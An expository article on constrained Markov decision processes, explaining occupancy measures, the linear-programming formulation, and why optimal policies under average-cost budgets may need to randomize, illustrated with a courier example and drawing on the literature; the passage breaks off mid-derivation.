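# Randomized optimal policies in constrained Markov decision processes, and what they mean for fair chances and fair results

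## What does a constrained Markov decision process ask for?

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that makes a long series of decisions under uncertainty. The agent tries to maximize its reward while keeping the average amount of one or more other quantities, called costs, below fixed limits. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Gan and Mandal, 2026) lists energy, risk, and failures to deliver a promised level of service as the usual costs. The model comes from control theory and operations research. Its standard textbook is Eitan Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), whose publisher, Routledge, describes the subject as a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput. Researchers in reinforcement learning, who train software and robots by trial and error, now commonly use the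 model to express safety requirements.

In a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the best plan may have to make some decisions at random, even though without the constraints some plan without randomness would always do at least as well. Many people would also call a coin toss the fair way to choose between two patients with equal claims to one kidney. It is hard to judge whether these two uses of chance have anything else in common without first understanding why CMDPs can require randomness, and that takes some definitions.

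### States, actions and policies

A courier has one old van. Each morning the van is either ready or in the workshop, and these are the two *states*. When the van is ready, the courier chooses between two *actions*, taking the motorway or taking the back road. The motorway earns her 12, but one time in four the van breaks down and spends the next day in the workshop. The back road earns 8 and never causes a breakdown. A workshop day earns nothing, and the van is always ready the morning after.

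That is already a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a finite set of states $S$, a finite set of actions $A$, a probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a reward $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that $P$ depends only on the present state and action, so the chance that the van breaks down today doesn't depend on how it came to be ready this morning.

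The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward $t$ days from now by $\gamma^t$. The courier's $\gamma$ is 0.8, as if the business had a one-in-five chance of closing for good every evening. Some papers, such as *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024), instead add up undiscounted rewards over a fixed number of steps. Most of the theory carries over, provided the agent can base its actions on the current time step.

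A *policy* $\pi$ is a complete rule for choosing actions. Two distinctions matter, and they are independent of each other.

- A *deterministic* policy picks one definite action in every situation it can meet. A *randomized* policy (many papers write "stochastic") assigns probabilities to actions in at least one situation.
- A *stationary* policy looks only at the current state. A *history-dependent* policy may also use the date, or anything that has happened so far.

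"Always take the motorway" is deterministic and stationary. "Toss a coin every ready morning" is randomized and stationary. "Take the motorway on the first morning and the back road after that" is deterministic but not stationary, since the courier has to know what day it is. Deterministic policies can't randomize, but they can use memory, and McMahan's may depend on the whole history. With finitely many states and actions, only finitely many policies are both deterministic and stationary, and the courier has two, one for each road.

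The *expected total reward* of a policy is

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\right],$$

where the average runs over everything chance can do, including any dice in the policy itself, and over the starting state $s_0$, which comes from a given distribution $\mu$. Suppose the van starts out ready. If the courier always takes the motorway, her total $V$ satisfies $V = 12 + 0.8\,(0.75\,V + 0.25 \times 0.8\,V)$: today's 12, then either another ready morning or a lost day followed by one. That gives $V = 50$. The back road every day gives $8/(1-0.8) = 40$.

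### The budget

Each motorway trip now has a toll of 6. The toll is a cost $c(s,a)$, and a policy's *expected total cost* $C(\pi)$ has the same formula as $V(\pi)$, but with $c$ in place of $r$. Always taking the motorway costs 25 in expected tolls, while always taking the back road costs nothing.

A CMDP is an MDP together with one or more costs $c_1,\dots,c_K$ and a limit $B_i$ for each, the *budget*. The problem is

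$$\max_\pi\; V(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C_i(\pi) \le B_i \;\text{ for } i=1,\dots,K,$$

from the given starting distribution $\mu$. The maximum runs over all policies, with memory and dice permitted, as the reinforcement-learning theorist Csaba Szepesvári stresses in his blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*. (He writes the constraints the other way up, as quantities that must reach *at least* some threshold. Flipping the signs turns one version into the other.) A policy that meets every constraint is *feasible*. Give the courier a toll budget of 20 and a ready van, and the motorway policy is no longer feasible. The constraint is then *binding*: it lowers the reward she can attain, and her best policy will spend the budget to the last cent.

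The budget limits the average over runs, where a run is one complete course of events, so a single run can go over. Suppose the van starts in the workshop instead. The first toll comes a day later, so the motorway policy costs $0.8 \times 25 = 20$ on average and just fits the budget. But one run in ten gets through its first eight trips without a breakdown, and in those runs the ninth toll takes the total past 20. Many other runs also exceed 20, but later.

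A courier can live with a budget that holds only on average, but in other cases the overruns matter more. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) describes a policy with a cost of 0 in 90 runs out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, within a budget of 25, but one run in ten has a cost of four times the budget. The paper also reports results from simulated robots that steer around hazards. Constrained policy optimization, a standard algorithm, produced policies with a mean cost of 19 against a budget of 25, while the worst tenth of their runs averaged 139. Those figures come from only three training runs of an approximate learning method, so they are weak evidence about exactly optimal policies. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a cleaner argument for optimal policies, using a construction in which the overrun can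 be arbitrarily large. For example, suppose that with probability 1/100, bad luck adds a cost of 50 times the agent's budget. On average, that uses half the budget. The optimal policy uses the other half by taking, with probability 1/2, a rewarding action whose cost equals the full budget. One run in 200 then has a total cost of 51 times the budget, and the policy is still feasible and optimal.

Whether constraining only the average is a defect depends on the kind of cost. Tolls, electricity and waiting times add up across runs, and someone who pays the total bill may care only about the total. But a fuel tank limits each trip separately, so a self-driving car whose *average* consumption fits the tank can still strand some of its passengers. Similarly, a reactor that stays cool on average may overheat during a particular run. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process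 Systems Engineering* (2025), which supplies the reactor example, calls the guarantee merely statistical for this reason.

The stricter alternative is an *almost-sure constraint*, a limit that every possible run must stay within. McMahan also considers an even stricter one, the anytime constraint, under which the running total may never exceed the budget. The two differ only if some costs are negative. An almost-sure constraint could then let a car use more fuel than its tank holds, provided it refuels later. Gan and Mandal instead tighten the limit on average cost by requiring that, after every history that can occur, the expected cost *from then on* stays below a limit set for the current state. They worry that an ordinary CMDP lets low costs early on offset dangerously high ones later. A robot that has just entered a narrow passage full of people should be safe from there on, whatever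 the odds were when it left its charging station.

These are different problems with different solutions. An unqualified "CMDP" means the version with averages.

### Counting where the time goes

It is awkward to optimize over policies directly, because averaging two policies' probabilities doesn't generally average their totals. If the courier tosses a fair coin every morning the van is ready, her total is about 45.5, rather than 45, the midpoint between the back road's 40 and the motorway's 50. Motorway days sometimes put the van in the workshop, so the coin's bias also affects how often she tosses it.

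Changing what one keeps track of removes the difficulty. The *occupancy measure* of a policy records what share of its (discounted) time the policy spends on each pair of state and action:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \Pr\nolimits_\pi(s_t = s,\, a_t = a).$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the shares add up to 1. Some texts, including the lecture notes *The Fundamental Theorem*, leave it out, so their total is $1/(1-\gamma)$. If the van starts ready and the courier always takes the motorway, the measure is 5/6 for "ready, motorway" and 1/6 for "workshop".

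Reward and cost are both linear in these shares. The expected reward on day $t$ is the sum, over all pairs, of the probability of being at that pair times the reward there. Discount each day, add up the days, and the probabilities collect into $\rho_\pi$:

$$V(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a} \rho_\pi(s,a)\, r(s,a), \qquad C_i(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a} \rho_\pi(s,a)\, c_i(s,a).$$

The motorway policy yields a reward of $5 \times \tfrac{5}{6} \times 12 = 50$ and tolls of $5 \times \tfrac{5}{6} \times 6 = 25$, as before.

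Not every set of shares is possible. The time spent in a state has to come from somewhere, either from starting there or from arriving there:

$$\sum_a \rho(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mu(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} \rho(s',a')\, P(s \mid s',a') \quad \text{for every } s.$$

Any nonnegative $\rho$ that satisfies these equations is the occupancy measure of some policy. The equations, the budgets and the objective are all linear in $\rho$, so the constrained problem is a *linear program*, a type of problem that computers solve routinely. *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Tercan and Ozay, 2025) uses this form, as does most of the literature.

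Reading a policy back off the shares is easy. In each state, take each action with probability

$$\pi'(a \mid s) = \frac{\rho(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} \rho(s,a')},$$

and do anything at all in states that have no share. The result is stationary, and it has exactly the occupancy measure one started from. So every policy, however elaborate its memory, has a stationary twin with the same expected reward and the same expected costs. (*Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) has the same result for far more general state spaces.)

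The courier who uses the motorway on the first morning and the back road ever after has shares of 0.20 for the motorway, 0.76 for the back road and 0.04 for the workshop. Her twin takes the motorway with probability $0.20/0.96 = 5/24$ on every ready morning. Both policies earn 42.4 and cost 6 in tolls on average, although the first is deterministic and needs memory, while the second is randomized and needs none. They match only on average, because the first courier pays exactly one toll in every run, while her twin may pay none or many. A CMDP does not distinguish between them, because its objective and budgets depend on a policy only through its occupancy measure.

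### What is true without the budget

An agent can act optimally without remembering past states and actions, with or without constraints. Without constraints, it doesn't need to randomize either, because every finite MDP has a single deterministic stationary policy that is optimal from every starting state.

The reason is short. Let $v^*(s)$ be the highest expected total reward that any policy can get from state $s$. Since the future depends on the past only through the present state, $v^*$ satisfies

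$$v^*(s) = \max_a \left[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v^*(s') \right].$$

The bracket is the value of taking action $a$ now and acting as well as possible afterwards. The value of a randomized choice is a weighted average of these brackets, and an average never exceeds its largest item. So the agent can always take an action with the largest bracket in the current state. Szepesvári (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes*, proves that a policy built this way attains $v^*(s)$ from every $s$, even when compared with policies that can use the full history.

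Without a toll budget, the courier's $v^*$ is 50 when the van is ready and 40 when it is in the workshop. On a morning when the van is ready, the motorway is worth $12 + 0.8\,(0.75 \times 50 + 0.25 \times 40) = 50$ and the back road is worth $8 + 0.8 \times 50 = 48$. A coin toss between them is worth 49. She should therefore take the motorway, wherever she started and whatever happened last week. A coin toss is never worth more than the better road, and it is worth as much only when the two roads tie.

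The argument treats each state separately, which doesn't work with a budget. The budget limits an average over all mornings and all runs, so how much the courier can spend on a morning when the van is ready depends on what the policy spends on the others. The first consequence is that one policy may no longer be best from every starting state. With a budget of 20, always taking the motorway is optimal if the van starts in the workshop, because it costs exactly 20 and no policy does better even without a budget. If the van starts ready, the same policy exceeds the budget. No single stationary policy is best for both starting states. Tercan and Ozay also treat this as a practical nuisance, because a change in the starting distribution can mean solving the whole problem again.

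A constrained problem may also have no optimal policy that is deterministic. If the courier starts in the ready state, the only deterministic stationary policy within budget is to take the back road, which leaves the entire budget of 20 unused.

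## Why can the best policy have to randomize?

Randomizing can help even when there is only one decision. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions, Fast and Slow, and then the run ends. Fast has a reward of 10 and a cost of 1. Slow has a reward of 4 and no cost. The budget is 0.3.

Only two deterministic policies exist. Fast costs 1, which is over budget, so a deterministic agent has to take Slow, which earns 4 and uses none of the budget. If the agent instead chooses Fast with probability $p$, its expected reward is $10p + 4(1-p) = 4 + 6p$ and its expected cost is $p$. The budget allows any $p$ up to 0.3, and $p = 0.3$ gives an expected reward of 5.8.

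The budget would cover only three-tenths of Fast, and the agent can't take part of an action, but it can choose Fast three times in ten. It randomizes only because the action can't be divided, not to keep an opponent guessing as poker players do. This works because the budget limits the average over runs, so the agent can use 1, more than three times the budget, in three runs out of ten. If the limit of 0.3 had to hold almost surely, the best the agent could do would be Slow.

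With more than one decision, a policy can sometimes use memory instead of randomness. The courier with a ready van and a toll budget of 20 can use the back road on the first morning and the motorway every morning after, which earns $8 + 0.8 \times 50 = 48$ and costs $0.8 \times 25 = 20$ in tolls. That policy is deterministic, and no policy within the budget earns more. But she needs to know what day it is. If she looks only at the state of the van, she has to randomize to earn 48. The agent with a single decision has no past to remember, so the 5.8 it earns by randomizing is more than any deterministic policy can earn. The general argument below compares randomized policies with deterministic *stationary* ones, because those always suffice when there is no budget.

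### Deterministic policies are the corners

An occupancy measure can be treated as a point whose coordinates are its shares. For Fast and Slow, the possible points form a line segment from "all Fast" to "all Slow". A third action would turn the segment into a triangle. In general, the possible points are those that satisfy the flow equations and have no negative coordinates. They form a *polytope*, the equivalent of a polygon in any number of dimensions. It has flat sides, is bounded because the shares add up to 1, and contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. A *corner* is a point of the polytope that doesn't lie strictly between two of its other points.

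The corners of this polytope are exactly the occupancy measures of the deterministic stationary policies. The proof has two halves.

If a stationary policy $\pi$ randomizes between actions $a$ and $b$ in some state $s$ that it reaches, its occupancy measure isn't a corner. Let $\pi_a$ be the same policy except that it always takes $a$ in $s$, and let $\pi_b$ always take $b$ there. (If $\pi$ uses more than two actions in $s$, let $\pi_b$ keep all of them except $a$, in their old proportions.) A mixture policy that draws $\pi_a$ with probability $w$ and $\pi_b$ otherwise, then follows that policy throughout, has occupancy measure $w\rho_{\pi_a} + (1-w)\rho_{\pi_b}$. As with every policy, there is a stationary policy with the same measure; call it $\pi_w$. Outside $s$, $\pi_w$ behaves just like $\pi$, because $\pi_a$ and $\pi_b$ both do. In $s$, its probability of taking $a$ rises continuously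 from 0 to 1 as $w$ goes from 0 to 1, so $\pi_w$ is $\pi$ itself for some $w$, and the measure of $\pi$ lies strictly between those of $\pi_a$ and $\pi_b$. Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum, in *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs*, call this *splitting* a policy, and study when it is possible in problems with far more general states and actions.

Conversely, the measure of a deterministic stationary policy can't lie strictly between two other measures. If it did, both of those measures would have a share of zero wherever the deterministic policy's does, because shares can't be negative. The policies with those measures would then take the same actions as the deterministic policy in every state they reach. That would give them the same measure as the deterministic policy, which contradicts the assumption that their measures are different.

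With $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, the polytope has at most $|A|^{|S|}$ corners, and every point in it is a weighted average of those corners. So any policy, even one that uses memory or randomizes, has the same expected reward and costs as a mixture policy that randomly picks one deterministic stationary policy at the start.

This gives a second proof that an agent without a budget doesn't need to randomize. Expected reward is linear in the shares, so its value at a weighted average of corners is the same weighted average of its values at those corners. That average can't exceed the largest of those values, so some corner is optimal.

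### A budget makes new corners

Expected cost is also linear in the shares, so a budget cuts the polytope along a flat plane and keeps the side where the cost is low enough. The remaining part is a smaller polytope, and the highest reward is again at one of its corners. Its corners are the old corners that are within budget, plus new ones where the plane crosses an *edge* of the old polytope, which is a line joining two neighbouring corners.

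The new corners have to be on edges because a corner can't lie between two other allowed points. If a point on the plane were in the middle of a two-dimensional face, it could move in either direction along the line where the plane meets the face and stay within the budget, so it would lie between two allowed points. Where the plane crosses an edge, a point can move only along the edge, and one direction leads over budget.

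A point inside an edge is a randomized policy that mixes the two deterministic policies at the ends, which differ in only one state. If a policy randomized in two states, changing the odds in each state would move the point in a different direction, so the point couldn't lie on an edge.

Suppose we add a third action, Medium, with a reward of 9 and a cost of 0.6. The possible points now form a triangle with corners Slow, Medium and Fast, and a budget of 0.3 cuts off the corners Medium and Fast. The cut crosses the edge from Slow to Fast where the probability of Fast is 0.3, for a reward of 5.8, as before. It crosses the edge from Slow to Medium at the midpoint, where the cost is 0.3 and the reward is $(4+9)/2 = 6.5$. The remaining triangle has corners with rewards of 4, 5.8 and 6.5, so the agent should toss a fair coin between Slow and Medium and never choose Fast, even though Fast has the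 highest reward of the three actions.

If there is only one budget and some policy can meet it, then some deterministic stationary policy can too, because the lowest expected cost is also at a corner. Two budgets can rule out every deterministic policy. Suppose a lorry must drive through one of two villages, and the expected number of lorries through each village may be at most 0.5. Always sending the lorry through the same village breaks that village's limit. The only policy that meets both limits is to choose between the villages with a fair coin, whatever the reward for each route.

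### Solving for the policy

A computer finds the best corner by solving the linear program whose unknowns are the shares $\rho(s,a)$. The program has one flow equation for each state, as in an ordinary MDP, plus one row for each budget. The lecture notes *Linear programming formulation* give the program for an agent that minimizes one cost while limiting another.

The courier's program is small enough to solve by hand. Let $x$ be the share of "ready, motorway", $y$ the share of "ready, back road" and $w$ the share of "workshop". If the van starts ready, the program is

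$$
\begin{aligned}
\max\quad & 5\,(12x + 8y) \\
\text{subject to}\quad & x + y = 0.2 + 0.8\,(0.75x + y + w), \\
& w = 0.8 \times 0.25\,x, \\
& 5 \times 6x \le 20, \qquad x, y, w \ge 0.
\end{aligned}
$$

The two flow equations give $w = 0.2x$ and $y = 1 - 1.2x$, so only $x$ is left to choose. The reward becomes $40 + 12x$ and the tolls become $30x$, so the courier wants $x$ as large as the budget allows, which is $2/3$. Then $y = 1/5$, $w = 2/15$ and the reward is 48. This is the maximum over all policies, which is why the courier with the calendar couldn't do better.

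The policy comes from dividing the motorway's share by the total share of ready mornings, which gives $\tfrac{2}{3} \big/ \left(\tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{5}\right) = \tfrac{10}{13}$. On every ready morning, the courier should take the motorway with probability $10/13$, or about 77%.

That number is below $4/5$, which is the right probability for a mixture policy, in which the courier draws one of the two roads on the first morning and keeps to it for good. Always taking the motorway costs 25 and never taking it costs 0, so drawing the motorway with probability $4/5$ gives an expected cost of 20, which meets the budget. But if she took the motorway with probability $4/5$ *every* ready morning, her expected tolls would be about 20.7. A courier who always takes the motorway loses mornings to the workshop, and one who always takes the back road doesn't, so the two don't contribute equally many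 ready mornings to the average. Beutler and Ross (1985), in *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*, warn in a footnote that tossing a coin between two policies at every step doesn't simply average their long-run behaviour. Their proof doesn't need a formula for the right odds. One of the two policies is over budget and the other is under it, and the expected cost changes continuously with the coin's bias, so some bias must meet the budget exactly.

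### The best odds depend on the start

With a budget, the starting distribution $\mu$, which appears in the linear program, can affect which policy is best. Szepesvári's *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives an example with two states, L and R. In L the agent can stay or move to R. In R it can only stay. Its reward is 1 if it moves or is already in R, and 0 if it stays in L. A second quantity is +1 for being in R, −1 for moving and 0 for staying in L, and its expected total must be at least 0. Szepesvári sets $\gamma = 0$, so only the first step counts.

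Let $\beta$ be the probability that the agent starts in L, and $p$ the probability that it stays when it is there. The expected reward is $\beta(1-p) + (1-\beta)$, and the requirement is

$$(1-\beta) - \beta(1-p) \ge 0, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \beta(1-p) \le 1-\beta.$$

In words, the agent may move from L at most as often as it starts in R. The reward falls as $p$ rises, so the agent wants the smallest $p$ that the requirement permits. If $\beta$ is at most 0.5, that is $p = 0$. Above 0.5 it is

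$$p^* = \frac{2\beta - 1}{\beta}.$$

| Probability of starting in L | Best probability of staying there | Expected reward | Expected reward of the best deterministic policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 1/3 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.75 | 2/3 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 8/9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

When $\beta$ is strictly between 0.5 and 1, the agent has to randomize to earn the most, and the best deterministic policy earns exactly half as much. The loss can be larger or smaller in other problems. Memory can't help here, because the agent has no history to use at the first step.

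No single policy is best for all these starts. The policy for $\beta = 0.6$ stays in L with probability 1/3. If the agent uses it when $\beta$ is 0.75, the second quantity is $0.25 - 0.75 \times \tfrac{2}{3} = -0.25$, which violates the requirement. The policy for $\beta = 0.75$ is feasible when $\beta$ is 0.6, but then it earns 0.6 instead of 0.8. Always staying in L is feasible from every start, but it has the lowest reward of any policy for every $\beta$ above 0.

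An agent that starts in L should act differently depending on whether that start had a probability of 0.6 or 0.9, even though it knows where it started and its prospects from there are the same in both cases. Moves from L use up the surplus produced by starts in R, so the right odds in L depend on how likely the agent was to start somewhere else.

This is also why *backward induction*, the standard method for ordinary MDPs, can fail when there are constraints. It works from the last step to the first, picking the best action in each state separately. *Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes with State Constraints* (El Chamie and Açıkmeşe, 2015) studies problems that limit the probability of being in certain states at each step. It gives the example of rescue vehicles that search a disaster area but may enter the dangerous parts only rarely. Such limits make the decisions in different states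 depend on each other, so a policy found by backward induction may violate them.

### When does a budget not require randomness?

With a single budget, there are two ways for a deterministic stationary policy to remain optimal.

The budget may not bind. If the agent can earn as much with the budget as without it, then some deterministic stationary policy is both optimal and affordable. This is the case in Szepesvári's example when $\beta$ is at most 0.5. (It needn't hold with several budgets. If the two routes through the villages earn the same, the limits don't lower the attainable reward at all, and still only the coin meets them.)

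A policy that doesn't randomize can also be best when the budget binds, if the cut passes exactly through an old corner. Suppose the budget in the example with Medium rises from 0.3 to 0.6. Fast still exceeds the budget, so the constraint still binds, but Medium now uses exactly the whole budget and earns 9, more than any mixture within the budget.

Such an exact fit is unusual. When a single budget binds, every optimal policy has an expected cost of exactly $B$. If a policy's expected cost were lower, the agent could mix in a small probability of following the policy that would be best without a budget. That would raise the expected reward and, if the probability were small enough, keep the expected cost within the limit, so the original policy wasn't optimal. There are only finitely many deterministic stationary policies, with finitely many expected costs, and a budget chosen without regard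 to these costs will almost certainly equal none of them. For the courier with a ready van, the only two costs are 0 and 25, so an optimal policy for any budget strictly between them must randomize or use memory.

Lowering the budget from 0.6 to 0.59 rules out always choosing Medium, so the best deterministic policy's reward falls from 9 to 4. The best randomized policy still chooses Medium nearly always and earns about 8.92. A deterministic policy can also be worse than a randomized one when it uses the whole budget. Suppose the budget is 0.3 and there is an extra action with a cost of 0.3 and a reward of 5. Always choosing that action would use the budget exactly, but a coin toss between Slow and Medium would still earn more.

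Still, people don't choose budgets at random, and zero is a natural choice. If costs can't be negative, a budget of zero forbids every action with a cost in any state the agent reaches. What remains is an ordinary MDP with fewer actions, for which a deterministic policy suffices. More generally, the agent doesn't need to randomize when the budget equals the lowest expected cost that any policy can achieve. The cut then only touches the polytope along one of its faces, edges or corners, and creates no new corners. In the last row of the table, for example, an agent that always starts in L can only meet the requirement by never moving. Beutler and Ross left part of this case open because they allow infinitely many actions, and their method can break down there. The geometric argument covers this case for the finite, discounted problems discussed here.

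### Where the result comes from

Several authors contributed to the finding that constrained problems can require randomness. Cyrus Derman's book *Finite State Markovian Decision Processes* (1970) has a chapter that handles constraints through the long-run frequencies of state-action pairs. He shows that for a large class of problems with long-run averages, some stationary policy, possibly a randomized one, is optimal. Kallenberg (1983), in *Linear Programming and Finite Markovian Control Problems*, builds algorithms for constrained problems on linear programming, the only technique for them that he knew of at the time. He treats total rewards as well as long-run averages, and finds that with averages there may be no optimal stationary policy unless the problem has further structure. Two years later Beutler and Ross used a Lagrange multiplier, which puts a penalty on each unit of cost. They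 assume that one particular state can always be reached under every deterministic stationary policy. If there is a single budget, it binds, and some such policy uses strictly less than the budget, they prove that the optimal policy is either deterministic or tosses a biased coin at every step to choose between two deterministic policies. Just before the paper went to press, they improved the theorem with a note that the optimal policy needs to randomize in at most one state. Altman's 1999 textbook brought these results together, and Szepesvári cites it for the need to randomize. Researchers are still studying the geometry of problems with more general states and actions. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2025), in *Absorbing Markov Decision Processes*, analyse the faces of the set of occupancy measures.

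## How much randomness is needed, and at what point in a run?

With a single budget, the agent never needs to randomize in more than one state. More budgets can require more randomness, but with $K$ budgets the agent needs at most $K$ actions in total beyond the one per state that a deterministic stationary policy uses, however many states the problem has.

### One extra action for each budget

The proof relies on counting how many unknowns of the linear program can be positive at a corner. Each budget constraint becomes an equation, $C_i + u_i = B_i$, when we add an unknown $u_i \ge 0$ for the unspent part. The program then has $|S| + K$ equations, one for each state and one for each budget.

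If a solution has more positive unknowns than there are equations, those unknowns can change along some line while every equation still holds. Because they are all positive, a small enough step in either direction along that line keeps them positive. The solution therefore lies between two other solutions and isn't a corner, so a corner has at most $|S| + K$ positive unknowns.

If the agent reaches every state, at least $|S|$ of these are shares, because each state needs at least one action. That leaves at most $K$ extra actions. If the agent never reaches some state, none of the actions it takes can lead there. The flow equation for that state then doesn't restrict the positive shares, so there is one fewer equation and one fewer state, and the limit is still $K$.

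If part of a budget is left over, its $u_i$ is positive and takes up one of the places, which lowers the limit. So the agent needs at most one extra action for each budget it spends in full. The courier with a budget of 20 has three positive shares (the motorway, the back road and the workshop), equal to the number of states (two) plus the number of budgets (one).

The extra actions can all be in the same state. Suppose the agent choosing between Fast and Slow gets a third action, Loud, with a reward of 8. Fast uses one unit of fuel, Loud makes one unit of noise, and fuel and noise each have a budget of 0.3. The agent should choose Fast with probability 0.3, Loud with probability 0.3 and Slow otherwise, for an expected reward of 7. In other problems, the agent may randomize between two actions in each of two states. It may also need fewer than $K$ extra actions. For example, the optimal policy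 for the lorry that has to spare two villages uses both budgets in full with a coin toss between only two routes.

Ross (1989), in *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*, proved the bound for long-run averages. He assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, and that under every deterministic stationary policy the process has only one group of states it can keep returning to forever. There is then an optimal stationary policy that randomizes in at most $K$ states, and it can be found with a linear program.

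Without that assumption, there may be no such policy. Suppose an agent starts in room A, where every day has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. It can leave for room B, where both are 0, but it can't come back. The average cost per day may be at most 0.5. An agent that never leaves exceeds this limit. If it leaves with the same positive probability every day, it is certain to leave eventually, so its long-run average reward is 0. But if it tosses a fair coin on the first day and either leaves at once or stays forever, its expected average reward is 0.5. Discounting avoids this problem because the days before the agent leaves keep a positive share of the total weight.

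For discounted rewards, Feinberg and Shwartz (1996) proved the same bound in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* for problems that can have infinitely many states, provided the states can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Counting equations doesn't prove the bound when there are infinitely many states. The agent may also have infinitely many actions, but the sets of actions must be compact (roughly, closed and bounded), and the transition probabilities must change continuously with the action. The rewards must be upper semicontinuous, which means that if a sequence of actions approaches some action, that action's reward can't be lower than the limit of the rewards along the sequence. If any policy meets all the budgets, some stationary policy is optimal and uses at most $K$ extra actions.

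### Drawing a whole policy at the start

A mixture policy randomizes only once, at the start of a run, and can match the best policy by drawing from at most $K+1$ deterministic stationary policies.

We can prove this by representing each policy as a point whose $K+1$ coordinates are its expected reward and its $K$ expected costs. Every policy's point is a weighted average of the points of deterministic stationary policies, but there can be $|A|^{|S|}$ such policies. By Carathéodory's theorem, any weighted average of a set of points in $d$ dimensions is also a weighted average of at most $d+1$ of them.

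The argument resembles the one about corners. Take a weighted average of $n > d+1$ points $p_1, \dots, p_n$. There are numbers $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$, not all zero, with

$$\sum_i \lambda_i = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_i \lambda_i\, p_i = 0,$$

because these are only $d+1$ equations for more than $d+1$ unknowns. Adding a multiple of the $\lambda_i$ to the weights changes neither their sum nor the average. Increase the multiple until some weight falls to zero, drop that point, and repeat until only $d+1$ are left.

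With $d = K+1$ coordinates, this gives $K+2$ policies, one more than promised. The best policy needs one fewer because its point is on the boundary of the attainable set. If it were inside, another policy would have the same costs and a higher reward. Every boundary point of a convex set lies on a hyperplane that has the whole set on one side. An average of points from that side can be on the hyperplane only if all of those points are. The hyperplane has $K$ dimensions, so Carathéodory's theorem now gives $K+1$ policies.

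The choice between Slow, Medium and Fast has one budget, so each policy can be plotted by its expected cost and expected reward, and the possible points form a triangle. To get an expected cost of 0.3 and an expected reward of exactly 6, which is a point inside the triangle, the agent must use all three actions, with probabilities 9/14, 2/14 and 3/14 respectively. If the agent instead chooses between Slow and Medium with a fair coin, it gets an expected reward of 6.5 at the same expected cost. This point is directly above the first, on the triangle's edge.

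### Payoffs that depend on the whole run

The proof so far assumes that rewards and costs add up step by step. A deadline doesn't fit that assumption, since arriving a minute late may be as bad as arriving an hour late. *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients* (Main and Randour, 2025) allows payoffs that depend on the entire run in almost any way.

In one example, a commuter can cycle to work or try to take a train, which a strike is likely to delay. She wants a probability above 90% of arriving within 40 time units and an average journey below 27 time units. No deterministic policy achieves both, even if she remembers how often she has already tried the train. But she can achieve both by choosing at random between two plans before she sets out, either to keep trying the train or to try it twice and then cycle.

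Main and Randour's general theorem assumes that every payoff has a finite expectation under every policy. This covers discounted sums and the probability of any event defined on runs. Under this assumption, any randomized policy's expected payoffs can be matched exactly by a mixture of finitely many deterministic policies. With $d$ payoffs, $d+1$ policies are enough. If the agent only wants to do at least as well on every payoff, $d$ are enough, because it can raise all the payoffs from any attainable point by the same amount until it reaches the boundary of the attainable set. The commuter has two payoffs and needs two plans. A CMDP with $K$ budgets has $K+1$ payoffs, so $K+1$ policies are again enough, although here the deterministic policies may need memory.

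Main and Randour begin their proof by supposing that the agent makes all its random choices in advance. It then follows a deterministic policy, so any randomized policy is an average over deterministic ones. That average may involve infinitely many policies, and the hard part is showing that finitely many can match it exactly. To do so, they first consider payoffs in strict order of priority, where a gain on a less important payoff never makes up for a loss on a more important one. In that case, some deterministic policy is always at least as good as any given randomized policy. They conclude that in many problems, randomness is useful only for balancing one payoff against another.

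The theorem can fail if an expected payoff can be infinite. Suppose an agent gains 1 each time it goes round a loop, and its other goal is to leave the loop eventually with probability 1. A deterministic agent that leaves after $n$ rounds gains only $n$, and one that never leaves misses its other goal. A randomizing agent can have an infinite expected gain and still leave with probability 1, by tossing a fair coin after 1, 2, 4, 8, … rounds to decide whether to leave. It leaves after $2^r$ rounds with probability $1/2^{r+1}$, so each of the infinitely many possible exits contributes ½ to the expected gain. A mixture of finitely many deterministic policies that leaves with probability 1 has a finite expected gain, though that gain can be as large as one likes.

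With payoffs this general, randomness can't always replace memory either. In another of their examples, an agent that goes round a loop $r$ times before leaving gets $1 + 4\left(\tfrac34\right)^r$ on one payoff and $2 - 2\left(\tfrac12\right)^r$ on the other. Each $r$ gives a different corner of the attainable set, and the agent can reach it only by counting to exactly $r$. In an ordinary discounted CMDP, for every policy there is a stationary one with the same payoffs, but here the two payoffs change with $r$ at different rates, so randomizing can't replace counting.

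### From a coin at every step to a draw at the start

An agent that has solved the linear program has a stationary policy, which may toss a coin every day. To turn it into a mixture, the agent can split it, as in the proof about corners. If $\sigma$ is the policy, $y$ a state in which it randomizes, and $\sigma[y,a]$ the version that always takes $a$ in $y$, the weights that preserve the occupancy measure are

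$$w_a = \frac{\rho_\sigma(y,a)}{\rho_{\sigma[y,a]}(y)},$$

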